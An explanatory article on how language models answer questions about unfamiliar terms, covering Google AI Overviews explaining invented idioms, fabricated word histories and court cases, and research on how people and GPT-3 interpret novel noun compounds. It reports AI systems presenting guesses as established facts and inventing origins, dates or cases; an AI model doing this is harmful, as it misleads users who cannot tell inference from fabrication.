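# Sensible inference and fabrication when language models meet unfamiliar terms

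## The problem of an unfamiliar term

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to generate new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models, and people often ask them what words and phrases mean. Usually the phrase appears many times in the text the model learned from. Sometimes it does not appear at all, because the user misheard it, invented it, or found it in a document whose writer invented it. The model can then reasonably infer a likely meaning from the parts of the phrase, but it can also give an origin, date or inventor without any basis. Both often appear in the same paragraph and the same tone, so a user who does not know the term will have trouble telling them apart.

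### You can't lick a badger twice

The best-known case dates from April 2025 and concerns Google's AI Overviews, the AI-generated answers shown above ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the feature, describes it as the form of generative AI that people encounter most widely and most passively. Meaghan Wilson-Anastasios, an author, noticed that typing a nonexistent saying into Google with the word "meaning" after it could produce an explanation of the saying. Greg Jenner, a historian and podcast host, tried this with a line he had just invented, "You can't lick a badger twice", and got the answer that the idiom means you cannot trick someone a second time. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) pointed out that the search page could show such an explanation alongside a notice that Google had found no results for the exact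 phrase.

The reading itself is plausible. The frame "you can't ... twice" recalls "once bitten, twice shy", and "lick" is an old colloquial word for beating somebody. A person who heard the phrase from a relative would probably interpret it similarly. But the Overview also called the phrase an idiom, which implies that people already used it, and nobody did. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* made the same distinction at the time. It said that the explanation sounded like a logical attempt, and that the mistake was assuming the question was about an established phrase.

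The reading also presented a guess as an established meaning, a smaller fault that is easier to see in another example. Victor Tangermann's *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice* reproduces two explanations of the made-up phrase "the bicycle eats first". In one, the phrase is advice to cyclists to look after their nutrition, especially carbohydrates. In the other, it is a metaphor about learning balance before harder skills. Either would do as a guess, but each was presented as what the phrase means, even though a phrase nobody uses has no settled meaning.

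Reactions to the answers were split. Tangermann took them as a clear example of one of AI's biggest flaws, hallucination, in which a model presents something as fact without grounds for it, as when an Overview calls Jenner's line an idiom. (Researchers disagree about whether every error counts as hallucination or only a confident one.) Riley MacLeod, in Aftermath's *AI Has Come For The Horse In The Hospital*, also saw the danger in the answers' confidence, but objected to how they read as well. MacLeod argued that someone who hears the comedian John Mulaney's line about a horse in a hospital for the first time understands roughly what it means but would never define it word by word. The Overviews did define sayings that way. When the programmer Simon Willison asked about "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", the answer defined the swan and the hurricane separately, with the swan as a symbol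 of something small and harmless.

Android Authority's *Here's what's going on with Google's funny explanations of made-up expressions* (2025), published the same day, partly defended the Overviews. It argued that new expressions appear all the time, that people misremember old ones, and that the Overviews did a decent job of working out what a speaker could have meant. It objected that users could not tell whether Google was citing a source or guessing.

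The two camps disagree less than they seem to. MacLeod accepts that people can make sense of phrases they have never met, and the other camp accepts that the page failed to mark a guess as a guess. They still disagree about whether the guess is worth having. Google's statement did not really address that disagreement. The company described such queries as "false premise" searches, said its systems look for the most relevant results in whatever limited content exists, and told Android Authority that it had made changes to keep Overviews away from "data voids", topics on which the web holds little or nothing.

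Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, studied earlier absurd AI answers and argued that the people who ask for them want something funny to share, not the truth. They already know, for example, that they shouldn't eat rocks. This seems correct about Jenner and his imitators, so the episode tells us almost nothing about how often people are misled. The sample is also skewed, since people shared the answers that made them laugh. SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* noted that not every random phrase produced a fake explanation, though enough did to cause wider concern. But Sarkar's argument applies only where the absurdity is obvious to everyone, and he says himself that subtler cases can mislead people who lack the background. An unfamiliar term is almost by definition a subtler case, since someone who looks up a half-remembered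 proverb wants to know what it means.

### From sayings to names

Names are easier to study than sayings, because the meaning of a real idiom often cannot be worked out from its words. One of Wilson-Anastasios's own queries was the name "peanut butter platform heels". Tangermann quotes the Overview's answer, which suggested that the name referred to a scientific experiment that used peanut butter to show how diamonds form under high pressure. Even if somebody has performed that experiment, nothing in the name connects the experiment with shoes.

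English speakers interpret such a phrase better by reading it as a compound, which joins nouns into a single name, as in "stew skillet". The last noun is normally the head, which names the kind of thing, and the words before it are the modifier, which narrows that kind down. A stew skillet is therefore a skillet, presumably one for cooking stew. Read the same way, "peanut butter platform heels" means platform heels that have something to do with peanut butter, probably its colour, with no experiment involved.

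Single words can be just as new. A nonce word is an invented string of letters that looks like a possible word but has no established meaning. In *"Actorive"??* (2026), a guest post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Matt Rips describes a chatbot that repeatedly used the adjective "actorive" as a term of art in a discussion of grammar. Rips could not find the word in the Oxford English Dictionary or through Google. When asked whether it was real, the chatbot said it was not, at least not as an established term. It added that the word was well formed and that a reader would probably take it to mean "having to do with actors" or agency. Google's AI instead suggested that "actorive" was an archaic or reconstructed variant that sometimes appears in early phonetic research or mistranscribed Latin.

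The chatbot's reply defines the word but denies that it has a history, and the parts "actor" and "-ive" are enough to justify the definition. Google's reply gives the word a history. One of the blog's readers found the same letters in a Latin quotation, but another explained that this was a coincidence of spelling, because the Latin combines the word for "to the actor" with a suffix meaning "or". Rips's chatbot then gave an account of how it had come up with the word. Rips agreed in the comments that he should have flagged that account as unreliable, since a model's explanation of its own workings is more generated text.

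### How a model answers about a word it has never seen

Before a language model processes a user's text, a separate routine splits it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list of typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or invented word is split into several. For example, "actorive" might become "actor" and "ive", depending on the list. In most current systems the list includes single characters or bytes, so any string can be split into tokens and a new word doesn't cause an error.

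The model turns the tokens into numbers and computes, for every entry on the list, the probability that it comes next. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and the model runs again. For a question *q* and an answer made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(*a*₁ … *a*ₙ | *q*) = P(*a*₁ | *q*) × P(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *q*, *a*₁ … *a*ₙ₋₁)

None of the factors in that product is the probability that the term exists, and the procedure has no step that checks whether the term is in a dictionary. A model can still reply that it does not know a word, but it does so when training has made that reply a likely continuation.

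In a model's training text, an explanation nearly always comes after a saying and the word "meaning", because people write these explanations for sayings that exist. Mark Honeychurch, a programmer with the NZ Skeptics, gave a similar account in RNZ's *Pretty damn average* (2025). He said that a model trained on many explanations of idioms follows the same pattern when given a phrase that looks like an idiom.

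AI Overviews add a search step, which should help but may not in a data void. SAN searched for the meaning of "milk the thunder" and got an Overview that cited an article on odd English phrases. The article explains "steal someone's thunder" and, separately, "crying over spilt milk", but never mentions milking thunder. The search had matched each half of the phrase to a different idiom, and the citation made the result look researched. A later repeat of the search brought up entirely different sources. Willison's swan phrase came with links about "black swan" events, including one about a hurricane.

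None of this excuses the answer. Sarkar observes that people who explain a model's answer by how the model works tend to blame the user for asking a bad question, but it is reasonable to ask what a phrase means.

### Four situations that look the same

Suppose a user types a term that the model does not recognise. At least four different things could be going on.

An unfamiliar term may be real but rare. In *Badger-licking test proves AI is not as smart as it's cracked up to be*, Terry Prone tested Google on an Irish proverb, "Aithníonn ciaróg ciaróg eile", roughly "it takes one to know one". Prone had believed since school that the insect in it was an earwig. Google's AI answer correctly identified it as a beetle. It then gave an earwig version in Irish that looks much more like a word-for-word construction than anything people say.

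The user may also have just coined the term, like Jenner with his badger or a cook who writes "stew skillet" in a recipe. Coinages can enter common use, as "Life is like a box of chocolates" did when it went from a line in the film *Forrest Gump* to an ordinary English proverb.

The term may also name something that does not exist. In 2023, according to Engadget, a judge fined two American lawyers $5,000 over a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up and that opposing lawyers could not find. Anyone who had then asked a chatbot about one of those cases would have been asking in good faith. A case name indicates who supposedly sued whom, but not whether a court ever heard the case.

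Finally, the string may mean nothing. In *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, Barry Schwartz (2026) describes entering what looked like a bad typo and getting an Overview suggesting that it might be a typo or random keyboard input and asking what he needed.

Keyboard mashing is often recognizable from its form, but the other three need not differ in form at all. In *FFE-HALLU*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) made some of their fake Persian idioms by changing one important word in a real one. For example, Persian speakers say that the moon won't stay behind the clouds, and the fake version replaces "moon" with "sun". The fake is grammatical, and its image is, if anything, more natural. Telling the two apart requires knowing what Persian speakers actually say. The six models tested accepted between about one in seven and more than four in five of the paper's fake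 idioms.

### Why one policy will not do

A model that always answers handles the Irish proverb well. With the badger, it gives a reasonable interpretation but leaves a false impression. With the court case, it does real damage, because a useful answer would say what the court decided, and there was no decision. With random letters, it has nothing to work from and must make everything up.

The opposite policy is abstention, declining to answer or saying that one cannot confirm the term, as in the reply to Schwartz's typo. Always abstaining is safe for the typo and the imaginary lawsuit. However, it also withholds the meaning of a real proverb from someone who wants it, and it does not help the cook, who knows that "stew skillet" is not in the dictionary and wants help with the recipe. Prone got a reply of this kind for "restless republics eschew carpet". It expressed sympathy over the lack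 of results, although a willing reader could find a meaning in the phrase.

Under the remedy Google described to Android Authority, an Overview should appear only when the system has enough confidence that the summary will be helpful and of high quality. Each query still results in either an Overview or none. If the confidence score doesn't distinguish rare proverbs from newly invented ones, raising the cutoff suppresses Overviews for both.

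A speaker who doesn't know a term can still offer an answer and hedge it, which means marking it as less than certain, as in "I don't know this term, but it is probably a pan for cooking stew." By June 2025 the Overviews had started to do something like this. Honeychurch, who tried them on "Better a skeptic than two geese" and other inventions, told RNZ that some answers now warned that the phrase did not appear to be a popular saying, and then explained it anyway. He counted this as a failure because the phrases were not real. That seems too harsh, since a friend who said "never heard of it, but I suppose it means one doubter is less trouble than two geese" would be behaving well. The answer becomes misleading if it follows the warning with a flat "it means", because then it hedges only whether the saying exists and presents the interpretation as fact.

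To judge an answer about an unfamiliar term, a reader has to check whether the name supports each claim in it. The name "stew skillet" supports the claim that the thing is, or would be, a skillet, and it makes a connection with cooking stew likely. It does not show that any shop sells one. If the answer adds that a Boston foundry introduced the stew skillet in 1887, nothing in the name supports the city, the foundry or the year.

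## How people interpret novel noun compounds

English noun compounds put two nouns side by side and leave out how they are related. A "stew skillet" could be a skillet for cooking stew, a skillet the colour of stew, or the skillet that somebody spilled stew on last night, but most people who meet the phrase for the first time think of the cooking pan. Since the 1970s, linguists and psychologists have studied how people reach these interpretations, often by showing them a novel compound (a combination of two nouns they have not met before) and asking what it means.

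Much of this research deals with endocentric compounds, which name a kind of their head, as "soup spoon" names a kind of spoon. An exocentric compound names something outside the head's category. A ladyfinger, for instance, is a small sponge biscuit, which a reader could not work out from "lady" and "finger".

### A short list of relations

Li, Carlson and Potts (2022), in *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*, credit Pamela Downing with the groundbreaking 1977 study of how people coin and understand new compounds. Downing proposed that speakers use a compound to point out an object by one of its noticeable features. Her example "apple-juice seat" could mean the seat with apple juice in front of it. People in a room with one glass of juice on the table can tell which seat is meant, but someone outside the room couldn't work out the meaning from the two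 nouns alone.

Judith Levi (1978) sorted the unstated relations between the nouns in a compound into nine types, such as CAUSE, HAVE, IN and FOR. A flu pill, for example, is a pill FOR flu. If these nine types cover most compounds, a hearer only has to choose from a short list.

Each relation specifies only a little of a compound's meaning. The relation FOR covers both flu pills, which are meant to get rid of flu, and fertility pills, which are meant to increase fertility. A hearer needs to know that people want children and don't want flu, which no list of relations contains. *A Reanalysis of the CARIN Theory of Conceptual Combination* (Maguire, Devereux and colleagues, 2007) takes this example from Downing. The researchers ran into the same problem when they sorted 3,501 real compounds into a longer list of sixteen relations. "Family activities" fitted at least five of them. When two of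 the researchers classified the same sample separately, they agreed on 68% of it. The team found no relation that fitted some compounds, such as "music journalist".

### What people remember about the modifier

Those sixteen relations belong to CARIN ("competition among relations in nominals"), a model Christina Gagné and Edward Shoben proposed in *Influence of Thematic Relations on the Comprehension of Modifier-Noun Combinations* (1997). They suggested that people remember how often a modifier has gone with each relation, and that a frequent relation comes to mind more easily. On this account, "mountain goat", a goat LOCATED in the mountains, should be easier to understand than "mountain range", a range MADE OF mountains, because "mountain" usually gives a location.

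To estimate the frequencies, Gagné and Shoben paired 91 modifiers with 91 heads. Of the 8,281 resulting phrases, they kept the 3,239 that made sense and classified each by its relation. LOCATED accounted for .82 of the phrases beginning with "mountain", and MADE OF for .01. The first version of their formula turns such proportions into a strength:

strength = P(needed) / (P(needed) + P₁ + P₂ + P₃)

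P(needed) is the proportion for the relation that the compound requires, and P₁ to P₃ are the proportions for the modifier's three most frequent other relations. Suppose two other relations share the remaining .17 for "mountain". Then the ratio for "mountain goat" is .82 / (.82 + .17 + .01) = .82, and the ratio for "mountain range" is .01 / (.01 + .82 + .17) = .01. In the experiments, people did judge a compound sensible faster when it used one of the modifier's frequent relations. How frequent the relation was for the head noun made no reliable difference, which is surprising, since something about the word "range" must stop people from looking for a range located on a mountain.

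Maguire and colleagues found several problems with this. Pairing nouns mechanically produces phrases that nobody uses, so they took real compounds from the British National Corpus, a collection of over 100 million words. In the corpus, LOCATED accounted for only 51% of the "mountain" compounds. The original and corpus figures differed even more for "servant", because in most real compounds the head IS a servant, as in "servant girl", and the original set of heads had few nouns that could be servants. If remembered frequencies drive the effect, more realistic frequencies should predict people's response times better, but they did not. The correlation was −.33 with the corpus frequencies and −.34 with the original ones.

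The formula also fails to measure competition. A relation with a proportion of .50 gets a strength of .50 whether it faces a single rival at .50 or three rivals at about .17 each, although only the first case is a close contest. Gagné and Shoben's final version replaces every P with e^(−αP), where α is a number they fitted to the response times:

strength = e^(−αP(needed)) / (e^(−αP(needed)) + e^(−αP₁) + e^(−αP₂) + e^(−αP₃))

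With their value of α = 36, a term shrinks very quickly as P grows, so the rarest relation in the sum dominates the result. Maguire and colleagues give an example in which the needed relation is at .40. If the competing relations are at .50, .10 and 0, the output is 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, and if they are at .30, .30 and 0, it is 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. The two outputs are nearly identical, even though the needed relation is the most common one only in the second case.

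This damages the model more than the idea behind it. Maguire and colleagues accept that a compound is easier when the right relation is readily available, but they doubt that counting past uses makes it available. A mountain is a place, and that fact alone could explain both why "mountain" so often gives a location and why people find such readings easy. The idea that relations compete may also hold. Benjamin and Schmidtke (2023) cite experiments in which people were slower with established compounds such as "moonlight" when more relations were in contention, and they extended the question to novel compounds like "grassladder".

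### Borrowing a property

Some readings transfer a property from one noun to the other instead of linking the two by a relation. An "octopus apartment" could be an apartment where an octopus lives, but it could also be one with eight rooms, as Lynott and Connell (2010) point out.

Edward Wisniewski and his colleagues explained property transfer as a result of comparison. Costello and Keane (1997), in *Polysemy in Conceptual Combination*, illustrate the account with "elephant bird". A reader compares what they know about elephants and birds and notices that the two differ greatly in size. The reader then transfers the elephant's size to the bird and takes "elephant bird" to mean a big bird. The head noun must have a dimension to which the property can apply. "Feather luggage" can mean light luggage because the weight of luggage matters to people, but "feather storage" is unlikely to mean light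 storage.

Property readings made up between 30% and 50% of the answers in the studies by Wisniewski and colleagues that asked for one meaning per compound, about the same as relation readings. CARIN accounts for them awkwardly, as a fallback for when no ordinary relation fits. Wisniewski and Bradley Love argued in 1998 for two separate processes, and Lynott and Connell found some support for this by varying which noun carried the stress. People produced property readings faster when both nouns had equal stress, while stress had little effect on relation readings, which would be hard to explain with a single process.

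Sometimes people even interpret a compound as naming a kind of modifier rather than a kind of head. Wisniewski and Gentner (1991) asked people to define new noun pairs. As expected, the modifier often filled a slot in the head concept, such as its location or function. But one person defined a "chair ladder" as a chair that somebody has to use as a ladder.

### Why a cactus fish is prickly

A reader could come up with any of these readings, but some seem much better than others. Fintan Costello and Mark Keane proposed that three constraints determine which readings of a compound such as "cactus fish" seem better, and that the same process produces both relation and property readings.

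The first constraint is diagnosticity, which their 1997 paper still calls inclusion. A good reading uses properties that set each concept apart from similar ones. "Prickly fish" is a better reading of "cactus fish" than "green fish" because many plants are green but few are prickly. The reading must also keep what is distinctive about fish, so "a cactus with a fishy smell" would be a poor one.

An interpretation is plausible if the thing it describes could exist, judging by what goes together in things the reader already knows. A "cactus fish" understood as a fish with spines on its skin easily meets this constraint. For the same reason, Costello and Keane expect people to put an angel pig's wings on its torso and not on its tail. A reader can accept this interpretation of "cactus fish" without believing that there are any.

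Finally, the reading must be informative, meaning that it adds something neither noun conveys alone. "A fish that lives in water" is true of any cactus fish but doesn't explain the word "cactus".

The constraints explain why a small change in the head noun can make a new reading plausible. *Flexible Shortcuts* (Connell and Lynott, 2012) notes that a "cactus beetle" could be green and prickly or could feed on cacti. The second reading is much less plausible for a "cactus fish".

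Costello and Keane tested the theory on students in Dublin, who gave as many meanings as they could think of for 24 new compounds. The students gave an average of 2.24 meanings per compound, and sometimes as many as six. Of the 1,019 meanings, 46% were relation readings and 33% were property readings. Another 15% referred to things that already have a name, as when somebody took "bed pencil" to mean a pencil case. Compounds whose head noun named an artifact (a thing that people make for a purpose) drew slightly more meanings than those whose head noun named a natural kind, such as an animal or plant (2.36 against 2.12). Costello and Keane had predicted this because artifacts come with several roles to fill. For example, the elephant in "elephant gun" could be the gun's target or its user.

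### Artifacts and natural kinds

That difference between artifacts and natural kinds matters more for the type of meaning than for the number of meanings. *Compounds and the limits of compositionality* (Potts, 2024), a handout for a Stanford course, describes three studies that Beth Levin, Lelia Glass and Dan Jurafsky published in 2019. They hypothesized that people want to know how an artifact is made or used, so its modifier should refer to an event of making or use. For a natural kind, they expected the modifier to refer to something more essential, such as what the thing looks like or where it grows.

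They first checked 1,651 existing compounds from online databases about food, cooking, jewellery and minerals. Among names for artifacts, 57% had a modifier referring to how the thing is made or used, compared with under 6% of names for natural kinds. Among names for natural kinds, 84% had a modifier that described appearance, referred to a place or came from another language.

Existing names might reflect old naming habits, so the second study had 50 online workers invent new ones. Participants imagined that a subscription service had sent them something new, such as a green chickpea from Istanbul that is good for making hummus, and gave it a two-word name. For natural kinds, 96% of the names used the place or appearance, as in "Istanbul pea", while 51% of the names for artifacts used the purpose.

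The third study is the most relevant one here, because it asked what people thought a new compound would refer to. The percentages are shares of the readings that Levin and colleagues could classify:

| Compounds like | What the two nouns name | Read as appearance or place | Read as making or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stream vegetable" | two natural kinds | 85% | 15% |
| "stew chickpea" | an artifact, then a natural kind as head | 34% | 66% |
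| "stream wheel" | a natural kind, then an artifact as head | 12% | 88% |
| "stew skillet" | two artifacts | 7% | 93% |

The head noun largely determines how people interpret a compound when it names an artifact, but the modifier matters a great deal when the head names a natural kind. People take "swamp squash" to mean a squash that grows in swamps, since a plant could live in a swamp. A plant could not live in stew, so most people decided that a "stew chickpea" is for putting in stew. A rule based on the head alone would have got this wrong, because a chickpea, like a squash, is a natural kind.

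There are reasons to treat the 93% with some caution. Levin and colleagues first ran a separate study to find compounds that sounded reasonably natural, and the nouns were mostly for kitchen and garden things with familiar uses. "Making or use" is also a broad category that covers what a thing consists of, who uses it and when. Potts tested several of these compounds on 80 people, mostly by asking them to choose between two given interpretations. The results broadly matched those of Levin and colleagues but were less clear-cut for some compounds.

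### A quick no and a slower yes

People can also refuse to interpret a compound, and how often they do depends heavily on the question they are asked. Connell and Lynott used 27 novel compounds, including "elephant complaint" and "octopus apartment", in two experiments. In the first, people judged as quickly as they could whether each phrase made sense, and they accepted 31.6%. In the second, a different group pressed "yes" only if they could think of a meaning, which they then had to type in. They produced a meaning 68.5% of the time, even though this task was harder.

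*Flexible and fast* (Connell and Lynott, 2013) gives a fuller account, with results for each compound. Nobody in the first experiment thought "whiskey giraffe" made sense, but 59% of the second group found a meaning for it. For "elephant complaint", the figures were 24% and 81%. The answers differed this much even though thinking of a meaning took only 0.7 seconds longer on average than accepting a phrase as sensible (3.3 seconds versus 2.6).

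Connell and Lynott think that people use familiarity as a shortcut to decide whether a compound is worth the effort of interpreting, then work out its meaning from what they know about the things the nouns name. They measured how often the two nouns of each compound occur within a few words of each other in a huge collection of web text. In both experiments, people were more likely to accept compounds whose nouns often occur together, and rejected the others faster. But this measure did not predict how long people took to come up with a meaning, or reliably predict who succeeded in an earlier test without time pressure.

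Connell and Lynott chose compounds that most people in earlier studies had managed to interpret, so the 68.5% should not be taken as a success rate for arbitrary pairs of nouns. The experiments do show that a quick judgment that a phrase is nonsense is poor evidence that it has no reasonable meaning.

### From ducks to baby ducks

A person who works out that a stew skillet is a skillet can use everything they know about skillets to infer, for example, that it is probably made of metal and has a handle. According to one well-known model of how concepts combine, a new combination keeps all the typical properties of the head noun except the one that the modifier changes, so a blue apple is still round and has seeds.

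*Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults* (Connolly, Fodor and colleagues, 2007) found that people are less confident that a noun's typical properties still apply when the noun has a modifier. *The modifier effect in within-category induction* (Jönsson and Hampton, 2012) repeated the experiment with 29 students, who rated how likely sentences were to be true on a scale from 1 to 10. A student might see "Ducks have webbed feet", or the same sentence about quacking ducks, baby ducks or baby Peruvian ducks. Ratings were highest for plain ducks, lower for quacking ducks and lower again for baby ducks. The 2007 study had also found a further drop when a second unusual modifier was added, but the repeat did not find a reliable one.

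This modification effect is odd because Connolly and colleagues chose unusual modifiers that would have no bearing on the property. Being Peruvian, for example, doesn't change a duck's feet. Connolly and colleagues took the effect as evidence that people don't carry over a stereotype by default. On Jerry Fodor's view, all we know for sure about a blue apple is that it is blue and an apple. Jönsson and Hampton drew a milder conclusion, because they found that properties people thought very likely for the plain noun also tended to get higher ratings for the modified one. That would be hard to explain if people ignored what they knew about the plain noun, so people seem to carry the properties over, but with less confidence.

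Researchers disagree about what causes the discount. The obvious explanation is uncertainty, since somebody who isn't sure what a baby Peruvian duck is will be less sure about its feet. When Jönsson and Hampton asked people to justify their answers, some said they weren't sure the property carried over. Others used background knowledge or reasoned about why the speaker would mention Peru.

Gagné and Thomas Spalding attribute the effect to subcategorisation. People expect a subcategory to differ somehow from the category above it, they argue, or there would be little point in singling it out. They think uncertainty is the wrong explanation because the effect remained in four experiments that reduced people's uncertainty about the modifier, about the relation between the two nouns, and about whether the thing belonged to the head's category. The effect also appeared for subcategories with one-word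 names, like "mallard" for a kind of duck. In *If Birds Have Sesamoid Bones, Do Blackbirds Have Sesamoid Bones?*, Spalding, Gagné and colleagues (2019) examined the same question for established compounds such as "blackbird".

The result for one-word names is probably the strongest evidence for their view, since "mallard" has no hidden relation to work out. It doesn't fully rule out uncertainty, because a person can know the word and still know very little about mallards. But on either account, people treat what they know about ducks as good but inconclusive evidence about an unfamiliar kind of duck.

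### Does anyone memorise these meanings?

Potts quotes the linguist Barbara Partee as writing in 1995 that for compounds "there is no general rule for predicting the interpretation of the combination". For example, a toy store sells toys and a toy box holds them, but nothing in English grammar indicates which relation applies. Li and colleagues describe Partee's position as the view that compounds are essentially memorised, and they contrast it with evidence that people interpret new compounds predictably.

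Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because nobody had memorised "stew skillet" and people still agreed on what it meant. It explains established compounds much better. Bell, in *Does constituent disambiguation facilitate compound interpretation?*, mentions "bucket list", a list of things to do before one dies. The name comes from "kick the bucket", and someone who knew only the words "bucket" and "list" would probably guess that it meant a list of buckets.

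Partee's claim is also narrower than the summary suggests. She wrote that a speaker cannot generally interpret a new compound from knowledge of the language alone. The people in Levin and colleagues' study also knew what skillets are for and where squashes grow, so their agreement shows that meanings can be predictable without a grammatical rule for them. Levin and colleagues accept that the interpretation depends on context, and regard this as something to explain. The contrast between compounds and ordinary adjectives is also not that sharp. Potts repeats an older example of Partee's, in which "flat" means quite different things in a flat tire, a flat note and flat beer.

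### How much people agree

People agree most about what kind of thing a compound names. All four answers that Potts sampled at random described a stew skillet as a skillet. But the studies make this agreement look a little more complete than it is. Li and colleagues, who compared GPT-3's answers with the human ones, report that 141 of the original 798 explanations of 38 compounds were excluded. The coding rules threw out, among others, unintelligible explanations and those that did not treat the thing as a kind of whatever the head noun names, so readings like the chair that serves as a ladder would not have counted.

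Agreement about the general type of connection can also be very high, but it varies. It was 93% for compounds like "stew skillet", but for compounds like "stew chickpea" a third of the readings differed from the majority. The nouns themselves have to suggest a connection. Bell's example of an easy case is "polo umpire", because polo is a game and umpires officiate at games. A "police trailer", by contrast, could be a vehicle or an advertisement for a television series.

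People agree least about the details. Connell and Lynott's participants interpreted "whale knife" as a knife used by whalers or a knife with a picture of a whale on it. Neither interpretation is wrong, since the compound has no established meaning. Costello and Keane's students could usually think of two meanings each, so two people who give different answers might each accept the other's.

Seeing a novel compound in a sentence helps people interpret it less than one would expect. Bell collected compounds that occur only once in the British National Corpus and never in a second corpus of over two billion words. She asked people to paraphrase some of them, first alone and then in their original sentences. The sentence often settled which sense of the head noun was meant. If a character knocks on the door of a police trailer, the trailer must be the vehicle. But Bell's preliminary results gave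 much less evidence that readers agreed on one exact meaning for the compound. They could follow the story without deciding whether the police owned the trailer, worked in it or had parked it there.

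## How language models interpret novel noun compounds

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, explained "stew skillet" as "A skillet used to make stews." People who have never seen the phrase give much the same answer, but a model could produce it in several ways. Its training text might have contained "stew skillet" itself, or phrases similar enough to copy from, such as "soup pot" and "stew pan". Or the model might have learned something more general, for example that a noun before a tool's name usually gives the tool's purpose.

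Only the last of these is productive generalization. To show it, a model must interpret combinations that were absent from its training text, and must still do so when an experimenter replaces the familiar words with unfamiliar ones. For example, a rule about tools should work for any tool, including one the model has just read about.

Both conditions are hard to check. Outsiders could not search GPT-3's training text, so researchers look for compounds that are unlikely to be in it. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025), for example, randomly paired parts of existing compounds, removed real words, and kept 10,000 of the rest, including "zoodough" and "widowrise". These are almost certainly new, but nobody has established what people would take them to mean, so there is no standard for judging a model's answers.

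### Compounds from the next decade

Another way to guarantee novelty is to test a model on compounds that first appeared after its training text ends. Dhar and van der Plas (2019), in *Learning to Predict Novel Noun-Noun Compounds*, did this with Google's collection of digitised books. They trained a small neural network on compounds from the 1800s to the 1980s, adjusted it on those from the 1990s, and tested it on compounds that first appeared in the 2000s. For each new compound, they made a fake by replacing one of its nouns at random, so that "water absorption" became "water fox". The best version of the network classified 84.69% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

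The network did much better when it had information about how each noun behaves inside compounds. Without that information, its best score was 76.48%. This fits a familiar idea from research on people, that readers remember how a modifier is usually used.

Some of the network's apparent mistakes were correct, because a sensible compound may not have appeared in a book yet. Human raters gave "service ramp", which the network had accepted, full marks for making sense, and gave "funeral fish" zero.

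The test meets the first condition for generalization, but it doesn't involve meaning. A network can reject "water fox" without representing how water and absorption are related in the real compound.

Chen, Poeppel and Zuanazzi (2024), in *Meaning creation in novel noun-noun compounds*, found a similar limit in three older language models, GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. The models could predict whether people would find a meaning for a compound, and roughly how much effort it would take, but they missed subtler grammatical differences, such as whether the head noun does something or has something done to it. A "headache tension" is a tension that causes a headache, while a "coffee tension" is one that coffee causes. The human readings came from Chen, Zuanazzi and Poeppel (2022), *Deriving syntactic structure from novel noun-noun compounds*, in which 147 people interpreted 438 compounds, with about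 20 people for each. People took longer over readings of the "coffee tension" kind.

### Matching people's readings

Li and colleagues compared the meanings themselves. They treated GPT-3 as an extra participant in the study by Levin and colleagues that produced "stew skillet". They gave the model each of the 38 compounds as an ordinary question, as a label followed by a blank, and as a label followed by a blank after three worked examples. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The three researchers then coded each of the 456 answers without seeing which prompt had produced it.

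They then compared GPT-3 with people on each of the study's four types of compound. For each type, they calculated the percentages of readings that concerned making or use, appearance, and place, and correlated the model's three percentages with the human ones. With the best combination of prompt and temperature, the correlation averaged 0.93 across the four types, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

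A correlation over three numbers can easily be high, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. For compounds like "stew skillet", the human percentages were 93, 7 and 0. A model with 60, 30 and 10 would still have a correlation of 0.94 on that type, even though it gave the usual reading far less often than people did. The best-performing prompt also included three human answers, each showing the majority type of reading for its compound. Still, the other prompts also did well, and GPT-3 clearly gave sensible readings most of the time.

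Levin and colleagues' data might have been in GPT-3's training text, so Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with new compounds that shared no words with the old ones. They had no large set of human answers for these and mainly counted GPT-3's unusable answers. With the worked examples, about 6% to 11% of its answers were unusable.

One of the new compounds was "Biden burrito". GPT-3 suggested a burrito named after Joe Biden and a burrito that Biden eats, which are both fair guesses. It also described the phrase as a political term for a 2020 campaign event at which Biden ate a burrito on a live stream, though nothing in the name suggests a live stream. Li and colleagues coded how each answer related the two nouns, not whether it was true, so they list this answer with the others to show how varied the readings were. They excluded a reply saying that "stick broccoli" was not a real compound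 and was therefore hard to define, although that reply would count in a model's favour on a test for hallucination.

### When the words mean nothing

GPT-3 could have produced all the sensible readings from what it knew about particular words. Text about skillets often mentions cooking, so a model doesn't need the idea of an artifact to guess that a stew skillet is for cooking stew. To remove these associations, Li and colleagues replaced the nouns with the nonsense strings "gmtomflxri" and "putrlv" and defined them in the prompt.

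In one version, the prompt first defined "strawberry", "cookie" and "strawberry cookie". It then defined a gmtomflxri as a tropical yellow fruit and a putrlv as a piece of furniture, and GPT-3 had to complete a sentence beginning "A gmtomflxri putrlv is". A person would probably say something like "a table for serving fruit", and would at least know that it was furniture.

GPT-3 did badly, with about a third of its answers unusable even at the best temperature. Around 30% of these reversed the head and modifier, describing a piece of furniture as a fruit. Others repeated part of the example. The usable answers had a correlation of only 0.105 with the human pattern.

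The model has not seen the nonsense string "putrlv" before, so it can only use the definition and whatever it has learned about how compounds work. The poor result suggests that GPT-3's earlier success depended heavily on familiar words. Li and colleagues say only that they failed to find convincing evidence of anything more abstract.

But the experiment also made the task harder in ways unrelated to compounds. A string like "gmtomflxri" breaks into an unusual series of tokens, and *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that all models find it harder to produce text that departs a lot from familiar token patterns. Some definitions also gave very little information, such as the one based on "kangaroo", which was just "a mammal". And three of the eight artifacts that served as modifiers were places (a bedroom, a garden and a compartment in a car), which suggest where something is.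 This may be why 57% of GPT-3's readings for pairs of artifacts were about location, a reading people never gave for compounds like "stew skillet".

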